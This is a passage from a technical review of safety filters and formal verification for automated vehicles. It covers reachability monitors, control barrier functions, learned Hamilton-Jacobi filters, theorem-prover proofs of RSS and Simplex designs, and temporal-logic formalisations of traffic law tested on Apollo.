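*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* uses reachable sets in a simpler way, to decide when a one-tenth-scale racing car should switch to its fallback. The car carries lidar, a camera and a small onboard computer. Its main controllers included a neural network that steers from camera images. The network had learned to copy a path-following controller on a track without obstacles, so adding obstacles was a fair test of the switching monitor.

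Twenty times a second, the monitor works out where the car could go if it held its current command for one second. It encloses all these positions in a chain of boxes, allowing for errors in the model of the car. If a box touches a wall, a cone or the predicted path of another car, the fallback takes over and steers towards the widest gap. The main controller gets control back after 30 consecutive safe checks, which take 1.5 seconds.

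The boxes always cover more space than the car can reach, so the monitor can raise false alarms but should not miss a collision that is possible under the model. To reduce false alarms, the monitor repeats the calculation as many times as its 25-millisecond limit allows, halving the step length each time. Each repetition takes about twice as long as the one before. The car's computer did not run a real-time operating system, so the monitor could occasionally miss its deadline, though the researchers report keeping such misses to a minimum.

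The researchers judged the system effective in simulation and on the small car. Their experiments show that a cheap onboard computer can calculate reachable sets fast enough to be useful. They don't show that the whole system is guaranteed to be safe, because the researchers did not verify the fallback they chose, although it had worked well in races. Like the mission-level monitor, this one can hand over control too late for the fallback to help.

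The monitor also assumes that other cars will keep their speed and direction. This is reasonable over one second on a track where the opponents drive at 0.5 m/s. The monitor looks one second ahead because the car can stop within that time from speeds below 1.5 m/s. A full-size car in town needs several times as long to stop, and in that time other drivers can brake, turn or change lanes.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

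Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from a crash to find every state from which the car could not avoid it if everything outside the car's control went as badly as the model allows. All other states are safe, so a filter based on this method needs to intervene only at the last possible moment.

The method treats driving as a game between the car's command $u$ and a disturbance $d$, which can stand for another driver or a gust of wind. Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and let $f(x,u,d)$ be the state one time step later. The value $V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from step $k$ onwards if both sides play perfectly:

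$$V_k(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\; \max_u \min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\right\}.$$

At the final step, the value is the margin. A computer then works backwards one step at a time to the present. If the result is positive, some response keeps the car safe whatever the disturbance. For a car heading towards a wall, the boundary between positive and negative values is the stopping distance $v^2/2a$.

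The usual way to compute $V$ uses a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, each added variable multiplies the work by 100. A model with just the gap and two speeds needs a million points. A model of one car with two position coordinates, heading, speed and steering angle needs 10 billion, and two such cars need $10^{20}$. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) rules the method out for many interacting cars for this reason. Set-based prediction avoids this growth by treating each road user separately and ignoring how they would react to each other.

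### The smallest correction that keeps the margin

A control barrier function $h$ is non-negative in the states that the designer considers safe. The filter permits a command only if

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. When $h$ is large, the margin may shrink quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's.

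Take a car doing 25 m/s, 50 metres behind a leader that holds a constant 20 m/s. The designer wants a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, so

$$h = D - 1.8v = 50 - 1.8 \times 25 = 5,$$

where $D$ is the gap and $v$ is the car's own speed. The gap is shrinking at 5 m/s. If the car accelerates at $a$, then $\dot h = -5 - 1.8a$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the condition becomes

$$-5 - 1.8a \ge -2.5, \quad\text{so}\quad a \le -1.39 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

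If the planner commands zero acceleration, the filter changes it to −1.39 m/s², but it passes a command of −2 m/s² unchanged. If the planner keeps commanding zero acceleration, the filter gradually relaxes the braking. After five seconds the car is travelling at 20.8 m/s, 38 metres behind the leader, and it eventually settles 36 metres behind at the leader's speed.

This is much smoother than the fixed braking that RSS requires. The constant $\gamma$ determines how early the filter acts. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it would require braking at 2.5 m/s² immediately. With $\gamma = 2$, it would leave the planner's command of zero acceleration unchanged for another half second, then brake increasingly hard, up to about 1.7 m/s².

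With one condition, the filter takes the lower of two accelerations. When the car must also steer and avoid several obstacles, each obstacle adds a condition. The filter then solves a quadratic program, which finds the smallest change to the command that satisfies all the conditions. All this assumes the car measures the gap and speeds correctly.

### When the brakes can't deliver the correction

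If the leader is replaced by a stationary car 50 metres ahead, $h$ is still 5, so the state still counts as safe. But the gap is now shrinking at 25 m/s, and the same condition requires braking at 12.5 m/s². If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the filter's calculation has no solution, and the designer must have specified what to do next. The car could still stop in 39 metres by braking at that limit. With a limit of 5 m/s², it would need 62.5 metres and would crash from a state that counts as safe under $h$.

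The time-gap rule does not account for how hard the car can brake. A designer can instead use $h = D - v^2/2b$, where $b$ is the car's maximum braking deceleration. When the obstacle is stationary, full braking keeps this $h$ constant, so there is always at least one permitted command. For a moving vehicle ahead, the same reasoning gives the RSS distance.

Many published filters lack such a guarantee. Xu and colleagues explain that a function with non-negative values in safe states is only a candidate until someone shows that every safe state has a permitted command within the car's limits. No general method produces a valid function under these limits, so engineers often use unproven candidates. Filters built on them tend to fail in dense traffic, where cars merge quickly and pass close to each other.

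Xu and colleagues' solution is a filter that looks further ahead, predicting what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. The smallest margin in that prediction is the barrier value, and braking remains a permitted command while the value is non-negative. This resembles keeping a fail-safe trajectory in reserve, but it allows small corrections where some other filters would switch straight to full braking.

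### Several cars correcting at once

The margin between two cars depends on the commands of both, so if each car has its own filter, each filter must know how much of the correction the other will make. A common solution is to let each car use half of the permitted decrease in the margin. This split is exact if both cars adjust their commands continuously, because the margin's rate of change is then the sum of a separate contribution from each car. But real controllers hold each command for a short time, and Xu and colleagues point out that the cars' movements interact during that time. The margin can then shrink by more than the permitted amount even if each car stays within its half.

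Simplified shapes also cause problems. Many filters for groups of robots represent each robot as a circle. A circle around the BMW from the Munich tests would be 5.7 metres across, much wider than a 3.5-metre lane, so two cars driving normally side by side would count as colliding. Xu and colleagues instead represent each vehicle as a rectangle, and derive a way to split each pair's condition that stays valid over a whole time step.

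The filter was tested with learned driving policies in simulations of a real roundabout and a real intersection. It prevented all the collisions that the unfiltered policies caused. The alternatives tested either had collisions, lost their guarantee or used full braking far more often. Compared with recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles covering 115 kilometres in a roundabout, the filtered policies cut the median travel time by 14% without a collision.

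These results are impressive for traffic in which every vehicle runs the same filter. However, the guarantee assumes that all vehicles cooperate and share their states and routes by radio without delay, so it does not apply if even one vehicle has a human driver. The distance is also short, since most human drivers cover 115 kilometres without a collision.

### Learned barrier functions

A neural network can approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value without a grid, which makes larger vehicle models practical. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one for a car model with eight state variables and used it as a barrier function on a full-size electric car. The network also receives the shape of the track ahead and the assumed grip of the tyres, so engineers don't have to redo the whole computation for a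 new track. In each cycle, the filter tries 129 candidate commands, keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition and applies the one closest to the driver's. If none qualifies, a learned recovery controller takes over.

On a closed test area, a professional driver deliberately tried to leave a marked corridor. The filter kept the car inside in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 1 g, close to the limit of the tyres. It changed the driver's command 84% of the time, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver. It also kept the car inside when an automated racing controller replaced the driver.

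This is the strongest evidence from a real car that a barrier filter can counteract a bad controller at the limits of grip. But the tests were on dry pavement without other traffic. The car counted as "inside" if its centre of gravity was, so a wheel could have crossed the line.

In simulation, the filter had no failures in 330 runs at normal grip on 11 tracks that the network had not seen in training. A filter that fails on average once in 200 runs would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing such a test. The filter was weaker when its estimate of grip was wrong. The simulated car stayed inside the corridor when the assumed friction coefficient was within about 0.1 of the true value of 0.92. With an error of 0.2, it left the corridor in 40% of runs when the filter assumed too little grip and in 43% when it assumed too much. On a more slippery surface, overestimating grip by 0.2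 led to failure in 73% of runs.

Surprisingly, the filter could fail when it underestimated grip, because its own corrections could then push the car out of the corridor. Engineers therefore can't make this filter safe by assuming the worst road surface. In RSS, by contrast, a cautious braking assumption makes the following distance longer, which may be impractical but is not dangerous in itself. On the real car, the team tested only smaller errors in assumed grip, and the car stayed inside the corridor.

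Sahin and colleagues call their learned function uncertified. A positive value from the network is only an estimate that the car can recover, and if the estimate is wrong, the barrier condition does not guarantee safety. Testing the network on fresh samples can give a statistical bound on how often such errors occur, but the bound normally applies only to the car model and constraints that the engineers sampled.

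*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) applies a statistical check of this kind to a learned filter for a car that meets a pedestrian and has to infer what the pedestrian intends to do. If the check covers every case, a few badly wrong inferences make the whole filter look unreliable, and the engineers have to make it more cautious. The researchers therefore verified and used the filter only where they expected the inference to be reliable. In simulation, the resulting filter rejected fewer of the planner's commands, but the car needs another safe response when it can't tell what the pedestrian will do.

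## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave out

Nobody has proved that Sahin and colleagues' learned barrier function correctly estimates when a car can recover. Other researchers seek much stricter evidence by using a theorem prover, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Someone still has to write the statement to prove. For a car, that statement has to describe both the software, which acts at separate moments, and the car's motion, which continues between them.

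### A braking car as a hybrid program

A hybrid program combines software steps, which set variables and test conditions like ordinary code, with physical steps, which are differential equations that run for some length of time. It can also leave choices open, for example by allowing any acceleration between two limits. A proof must hold for every allowed choice, so it covers every planner that stays within the limits.

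Suppose a car is at distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle and travelling at speed $v$. It can brake at $b$ and accelerate at up to $A$, and its software runs at least once every $T$ seconds. In each cycle, the software either lets the planner choose an acceleration $a$ between $-b$ and $A$ or sets $a = -b$. The car then moves for at most $T$ seconds. In symbols, the program is

$$\big(\text{control};\; t := 0;\; \{d' = -v,\; v' = a,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; v \ge 0,\; t \le T\}\big)^*$$

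where the star means that the cycle can repeat any number of times. The safety property is that $d \ge 0$ after every possible run.

There are infinitely many runs, so the proof relies on an invariant, which here is that the car can still stop:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The engineer has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies safety, and that each cycle preserves it. The second follows directly, because $v^2/2b$ is never negative.

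For the third part, suppose first that the car brakes at $b$. Each metre it travels shortens its stopping distance by one metre, so the invariant still holds. If the planner chooses instead, the worst it can do is accelerate at $A$ for the whole cycle. The software can therefore leave the choice to the planner only if the car can cover that cycle's distance and still stop. This is the Simplex monitor's condition, with $T$ in place of the delay $\tau$:

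$$d \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 m/s, with braking at 7 m/s², acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and a control cycle of 0.1 seconds, the car needs 31.5 metres of clear road before the software may let it accelerate. The invariant requires only 28.6 metres, the distance the car needs to stop. Between those two distances, the car is still safe, but only because the software makes it brake.

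The argument covers a single cycle, so it holds for a trip of any length. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes this as a major advantage over many reachability methods, which cover only a limited time. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs, can check most of the algebra automatically, but a person usually has to find the invariant.

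### RSS in two theorem provers

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X to prove the RSS rule for following another car. Their invariant requires that the follower would stop behind the leader if the follower braked at its guaranteed rate and the leader braked as hard as it could. They also proved the rule for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake.

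A second pair of proofs shows that the RSS distances are the shortest possible under the model's assumptions. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. The proofs require the follower's guaranteed braking to be weaker than the leader's maximum, and would not pass a theorem prover without such a condition. The condition excludes the Porsche following the Civic, the kind of case in which Koopman and colleagues found that the formula fails.

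Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, checked RSS with a different theorem prover, Isabelle, and found gaps in the original pencil-and-paper proof. One step ruled out a collision because the leader was ahead at both the start and the end of a time interval in which it accelerated and the follower braked, but this is not enough to rule one out. For example, suppose the follower starts half a metre behind and 4 m/s faster, the leader accelerates at 2 m/s² and the follower brakes at 6 m/s². The equations put the follower half a metre behind again after one second, but half a metre ahead after half a second, so the cars have collided. The rule was still correct, and the team proved it by another route in about 700 lines.

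Extending the proof to any number of cars in a lane took about 100 more lines. The rule for sideways movement was much harder to prove and took 64 separate cases. A car has to stop before it can reverse along the road, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, which is why Strauss and Mitsch had left sideways movement for future work.

Crisafulli and colleagues also proved a less cautious version of RSS safe. The original rule requires a larger gap in case the follower accelerates as hard as it can during its response time, although the follower's own software has access to its actual acceleration. For a car travelling at a steady 110 km/h with a one-second response time, using the actual value reduces the required gap from 90 to 69 metres. If a fast computer cuts the response time to 0.03 seconds, the gap falls only from 40 to 39 metres.

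All these results depend on the assumptions that every car has perfect sensors, carries out exactly the acceleration it chooses, identifies every road user correctly, follows the same driving strategy and stays in its lane. Crisafulli and colleagues list these assumptions and call the one about perfect sensors unrealistic.

### Proving that the car completes the manoeuvre

A car that avoids every collision might still never reach the hard shoulder. Hasuo, in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, presents Goal-Aware RSS, an extension that also proves that the car finishes a manoeuvre. Its statements have four parts, written

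$$\{A\}\;\alpha\;\{B\} : S.$$

If condition $A$ holds at the start, then the manoeuvre $\alpha$ finishes, the goal $B$ holds at the end, and the safety condition $S$ holds throughout.

Engineers derive the starting condition by working backwards. Suppose the car must stop at a set point on the shoulder, braking at 3 m/s². If it enters the shoulder at 15 m/s, it needs 37.5 metres to stop, so it has to finish its last lane change at least that far before the point. That distance becomes part of the goal for the lane change, which sets requirements for the stage before it. The result is a list of starting conditions, each paired with a plan, such as "accelerate and merge ahead of the other car" or "brake and merge behind it".

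Hasuo compares the two versions of RSS in examples of this manoeuvre. In one, the car cut in dangerously when the planner ran without a filter. With ordinary RSS as the filter, the car was safe but never reached the shoulder, because the filter checked only for immediate danger. With the goal-aware rules, the car braked, merged behind the other car and pulled over. In another example, all three setups succeeded, but the car was faster with the goal-aware rules because it could accelerate and merge ahead. A proof can therefore make a filter less conservative by showing that a more assertive manoeuvre is safe. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to intersections.

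A proof that the car will arrive needs stronger assumptions about other drivers than a proof that it won't crash. Eberhart and colleagues, for example, assume that the surrounding cars hold their speed. Hasuo considers a full safety proof of real vehicles infeasible, partly because nobody has a complete model of their inner workings. RSS avoids the need for such a model by requiring only that each car obey certain rules, regardless of how its software works.

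### NASA's proof of the Simplex pattern

Researchers at NASA took the same approach to the planner. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used the theorem prover PVS to prove that a Simplex system is safe if three statements are true:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback can take over safely.
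2. The system stays safe while the main controller is in charge, and if the monitor's condition fails, the fallback can still take over safely.
3. Once it takes over from such a state, the fallback keeps the system safe.

An engineer who proves these statements for a particular vehicle gets the overall guarantee without repeating the general proof. The mission-level monitor lacked the second statement.

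Slagel and colleagues applied the result to a vehicle that has to stop before a wall. They assumed nothing about the main controller except a limit on its acceleration. While working on the proof, they found they also needed a limit on the time between the monitor's checks. Tests with a fast monitor might never have revealed this requirement. Their follow-up, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, covers drones and lets the main controller regain control.

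### From the model to a running vehicle

These proofs are about a model, not the software a car runs or the road it drives on. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, uses the proved model to derive checks that a computer can run in each control cycle. One check covers the controller's commands. In the braking example, it always accepts full braking, and it accepts other commands if they are within the acceleration limits and the obstacle is far enough away. Another check compares the car's measured motion with the motion the model allows.

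Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the model uses a braking rate of 7 m/s². After a tenth of a second of braking, the model predicts a speed of 19.3 m/s. On ice, the car might slow at only 2 m/s² and still be travelling at 19.8 m/s. The second check detects this mismatch, which shows that the guarantee no longer applies, but the car still needs 100 metres to stop instead of 28.6.

A second tool, VeriPhy, turns the checks and the fallback into machine code and proves that the code preserves the guarantee. This includes arithmetic, because computers round numbers while proofs normally use exact ones. (Strauss and Mitsch's translation of RSS into Python ignores this difference.)

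In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used both tools for a vehicle that follows waypoints along lines and arcs. They proved that the vehicle stays close to its path, meets the speed limit at each waypoint and can always reach the next one. The safety proof took 279 manual steps and the proof that the vehicle can reach its waypoints took 589, but KeYmaera X can recheck both in under two minutes. Engineers can reuse the proofs for another vehicle that fits the model by changing the parameters.

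The team tested the result on a simulated car, allowing it to deviate from its path by one metre. The table gives the average speed and how often the car's motion failed the check against the model:

| Course | Slow controller | Fast controller | Human driver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rectangle | 6.3 m/s, 8% | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 9.9 m/s, 41% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s, 4% | 4.7 m/s, 11% | 9.7 m/s, 21% |
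| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

On the first two courses, driving faster made the car depart from the model more often. The commands rarely failed their check, and the car never violated the safety property. But on the fast curves the motion check failed two-thirds of the time, so the proof does not establish why the car stayed safe there. Bohrer and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance on every course. A more detailed model would fit the car better but be harder to verify, and a larger tolerance would weaken the guarantee.

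### How a car can crash despite a correct proof

ModelPlex can detect some wrong assumptions, but only about quantities in the model. The braking example has variables for one obstacle, so if the perception software misses a pedestrian who steps out in front of that obstacle, both checks will pass until the car hits her.

The model can also leave out road users that the sensors detect clearly. When Prebet and colleagues verified a controller for highway traffic, they assumed that each car further ahead was faster than the one behind it. That assumption excludes a queue in which the leader runs into the car ahead and stops almost instantly.

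The braking proof also assumes that each cycle takes no longer than a time $T$. It holds for any $T$, but engineers have to choose a value that covers every delay and make sure the car never exceeds it. De Niza and colleagues could not guarantee this for their drone's solver.

Someone can also prove the wrong property. A car parked on a railway crossing satisfies "never hit anything". A subtler problem is that a hybrid program whose conditions contradict each other has no possible runs, so every safety property is true of it. The braking example nearly has this problem. Once the car has stopped, it can't keep braking without its speed becoming negative, which the model forbids, so time can't pass. Strauss and Mitsch therefore let a stopped car set its acceleration to zero. Proving that the vehicle can reach a goal, as Bohrer and colleagues did, is a good way to catch such mistakes.

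Finally, engineers can copy a correct result incorrectly. In NASA's follow-up paper, one drone follows another and has to brake before it gets too close. If the follower can be up to 10 m/s faster, brakes at 5 m/s² and checks the distance every half second, it could close the gap by 15 metres, 5 before it starts to brake and 10 while braking. The printed formula allows for only 9.4 metres, so it doesn't guarantee the stated separation. The formula in the PVS files is presumably different, and engineers should use that one.

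Prebet and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the highway simulator they used. According to its written specification, the "brake" command always slows a moving car. In the software, the command only lowered a target speed. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" changed the target to 15 and the car sped up. A filter proved correct for the written specification could therefore make the car accelerate in response to danger.

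### Verifying the planner itself

A neural planner is much harder to verify than a small filter. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe why earlier methods fall short. Some analyse the network but not the car's motion, so they can't establish that the car is safe. Others include the motion but cover only a few seconds of driving. Learned barrier functions can in principle give a guarantee without a time limit, but researchers had verified them for continuous motion only with simple linear controllers.

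VerSAILLE starts from a proved hybrid program and turns its ModelPlex check into a property to prove about the network. In the braking example, the network's command must pass the check in every state where the car can still stop. The hybrid program already accounts for the car's motion, so a tool that analyses only the network can prove this. If the proof succeeds, the network needs no filter, and the guarantee holds for a trip of any length. On a benchmark for avoiding mid-air collisions, VerSAILLE proved a network safe in some scenarios and mapped the unsafe states in others.

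Prebet and colleagues applied this method to a network that chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating on a one-lane highway. They had to train the network themselves because the existing ones used the misleading "brake" command. Verification took 3.6 hours and found the network unsafe, with 538 examples of crashes in the simulator's default setting. Verifying an improved network took 1.9 hours and produced 4,852 examples. These counts are not crash rates, so they don't show that the second network drives worse. But both networks failed at the simple task of following one car in a straight line, and ordinary test drives could have missed many of the failures.

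*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces exact logic solvers with a faster way of calculating limits on a network's output. This lets it verify larger barrier networks, but network size and the number of variables describing the vehicle remain the main bottlenecks. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also aims to verify larger systems, but its comparison with existing methods was still under way.

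Faster tools won't be enough to verify a planner that works from camera images. Prebet and colleagues could write down exactly which commands were safe because their network received the positions and speeds of at most five cars. Nobody has a comparable formula for which patterns of pixels show a child about to run into the road. Hu and colleagues describe a related difficulty with planners that use vision-language models, which process images and text. To check such a planner's decision, engineers have to translate vague safety rules into exact logic, and if they use another model as the checker, it can misinterpret the scene too.

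## Writing traffic law as formulas with priorities

A filter that only prevents collisions would let a car run a red light on an empty street. To check that the car also obeys traffic law, the filter needs each law written as a condition on things the car can measure, such as its speed and its distance from a stop line.

### A stop sign as a formula

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for specifying how measured quantities must behave over time. It combines comparisons such as "speed at most 0.1 m/s" using "and" ($\wedge$), "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. $\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}$ means "at every moment of the next 3 seconds", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment from now on".

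At a stop sign, German law requires a driver to stop and give way. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, made the stopping part exact. Before a car passes the line, it must have stood still within one metre of it for at least 3 seconds, and "still" means at most 0.1 m/s, to allow for measurement error. They used metric temporal logic, a close relative in which each condition is simply true or false. In signal temporal logic, with $d$ for the distance to the line and $v$ for the speed, the requirement is

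$$\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}\,(d \ge 0 \;\wedge\; d \le 1 \;\wedge\; v \le 0.1),$$

applied to the car's approach up to the moment it sets off across the line.

Robustness is the margin by which a car meets or breaks a formula. For a single comparison, it is the difference between the two sides, so a car moving at 0.4 m/s breaks "$v \le 0.1$" with a robustness of −0.3. "And" and "at every moment" take the smallest of the margins they cover, because one failure breaks them. "Or" and "at some moment" take the largest.

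Here is an invented approach to a stop line:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to line (m) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Speed (m/s) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest margin | −3.0 | −1.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The 3-second windows starting at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds score −3.0, −1.7, −0.3 and 0.1. The best is 0.1, so the car obeys the rule. If it had set off at 5 seconds, the last complete window would have started at 2 seconds, and the score would have been −0.3.

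The sign of that score is reliable, but its size is harder to interpret. The driver waited two seconds instead of the required three, but the −0.3 reflects the car's speed just before it stopped. The calculation also compares metres with metres per second, so measuring speed in km/h would change the score to about −1.1.

### From legal wording to numbers

The law doesn't mention 3 seconds, which Maierhofer and colleagues list among the settings that a user can change. A companion paper on motorways by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, explains that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts have to judge cases with incomplete evidence. A formula needs a number from the start, whereas a court can wait to interpret a phrase like "without undue delay" until a case depends on it.

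Exceptions add more of these numbers. On a German motorway, a car may not drive faster than traffic in a lane to its left. One exception lets it go slightly faster if that traffic is congested, moving slowly or queuing. The researchers defined "slightly" as less than 20 km/h, and "congested" as three or more vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at 10 km/h or less. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) suggests writing each rule as a premise and a conclusion, with the exceptions in the premise, so that the rule doesn't apply when one of them holds.

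A translation can also change what a law means. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) writes Chinese traffic law as formulas to test driving software. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula *requires* a car near the line to start moving within 2 seconds unless a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. A car that waits longer because a cyclist beside it is wobbling breaks the formula but not the article. According to the 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, some early work avoided this confusion by using deontic logic, which treats obligations and permissions separately.

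Traffic rules also differ between countries. Article 38 lets a car turn right on red if it doesn't hinder anyone. In Germany a driver may do so only at a green arrow sign, and only after stopping. A developer can reuse most of the building blocks, such as "distance to the stop line", but somebody has to redo the legal work for each country.

### Rulebooks: deciding which rule gives way

Suppose an obstacle appears in the car's lane, too close for the car to stop in time, and the only way around it crosses a double solid line. A filter that treats both "don't hit anything" and "don't cross the line" as absolute has no acceptable command left.

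*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the solution used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a more important rule less. In the example, the collision rule ranks above the line rule, so the car crosses the line.

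The order matters even when nobody is in danger. Censi and colleagues consider four ways of dealing with a stationary obstacle:

| Option | Blocked? | Crosses the lane line? | Too close to the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line a little | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line by more | No | Yes | No |

Being blocked is the worst outcome, and path length matters least. If keeping in lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the car squeezes past within its lane. If keeping clear ranks higher, the car crosses the line only a little, because crossing further would just make the path longer. A regulator could also leave these two rules unranked and let each manufacturer choose.

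A drawback of strict ranking is that any harm under a higher rule, however small, outweighs all harm under lower ones. In one of nuTonomy's planning experiments, the car was doing 9.5 m/s when two slowly approaching vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. It could not avoid both. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more gently. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities after public debate.

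Priorities also change what counts as a violation. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, describe a test in which a car fails only if it could have taken another path that broke only less important rules. Crossing the solid line to avoid a crash would therefore pass. They regard priorities under uncertainty as wide open. If keeping clear of pedestrians matters more than keeping clear of parked cars, but the software recognises pedestrians less reliably, it isn't obvious which way the car should lean. (Waymo's school-bus fix, also a change of priority, likewise depended on correct information about the bus.)

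### How often human drivers break the formulas

Recorded traffic offers a check on whether a formula describes normal driving. In the motorway study, Maierhofer and colleagues wrote nine rules and checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds:

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---:|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
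| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The distance rule was lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s², so a car following another at 30 m/s needed a gap of only about 11 metres. More than a third of vehicles still failed, partly because the rules must hold "at every moment", so even a momentary violation fails the whole recording.

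Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but the situations that would have tested those rules never came up. The results show only that the formulas for these rules raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic.

The researchers expect automated cars to obey the law without disturbing traffic because they react faster than human drivers. That is plausible for following distance, but faster reactions don't stop a car from disturbing traffic when it keeps to the speed limit and a fifth of the vehicles around it are speeding.

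For intersections, the group wrote five rules. About 90% of vehicles recorded at two German intersections satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so compliance among those that did must have been much lower. Many drivers rolled slowly past the sign, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. A filter enforcing the formula would stop where human drivers often don't, and the driver behind may not expect it.

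### Chinese traffic law on Apollo

LawBreaker covers far more law. Sun and colleagues found 60 rules in China's traffic regulations that constrain how a self-driving car behaves, and wrote 57 of them as formulas. The other three were too vague, including one that tells drivers to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff. They could test only 24 of the rules in their simulator, which lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights. Those 24 included none of the 12 highway rules.

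The tool then searches for scenes in which the car breaks a formula. It starts with random traffic scenes, keeps those in which the car comes closest to breaking one, and alters and recombines them. The test used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which received true object positions instead of sensor data. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules, and 173 of the generated scenes ended in accidents, though this is not a crash rate because the tool was looking for failures. Using robustness to guide the search helped only modestly. On average, the tool found about 23 of the 82 possible ways to break the rules, compared with 20 for random scenes.

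Two years later, *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) turned the same formulas into a filter. It computes the robustness of each trajectory that Apollo plans. If the robustness falls below a threshold, REDriver finds the first point where this happens, finds the quantity that affects robustness most, and changes that quantity.

In the paper's example, the light ahead will turn red. The plan puts the car 44, 30.66, 19.17 and 8.15 metres before the stop line at 0, 2, 4 and 6 seconds, and just past it at 8 seconds, when the light is red. The red-light formula applies within 2 metres of the line, so the scores start at 42 and fall to 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15. REDriver acts on the 6-second point, where the score falls below the threshold of 10, and moves it back by 7.7 metres.

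The repair leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, however. The car still crosses on red at 8 seconds, and it would have to average about 8 m/s over the last two seconds to get there, although the planned speeds are only 4 to 5 m/s. The method relies on Apollo's controller and on further corrections in later cycles. Unlike Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectories, the repaired plan is not guaranteed to be one that the car can physically follow to a stop.

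Sun and colleagues tested REDriver on junctions where Apollo tends to break Article 38, with 100 runs for each setting:

| Scenario | Runs that obeyed the law: Apollo alone | With REDriver, best setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 96 |
| T-junction with heavy traffic | 45 | 55 |

At the double-lined and single-direction junctions, Apollo was too cautious. It stopped at green lights when it had room to pass, and REDriver made it go. Much of the improvement therefore comes from enforcing the duty to move that the formula added to the law. This may be good for traffic, but a safety filter normally does the opposite. The improvement was smaller at the T-junction, where Apollo sometimes issued a stop command in the heavy traffic. This command overrides the planned trajectory, as it should in a safety system, so in some cases REDriver's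 changes did not take effect.

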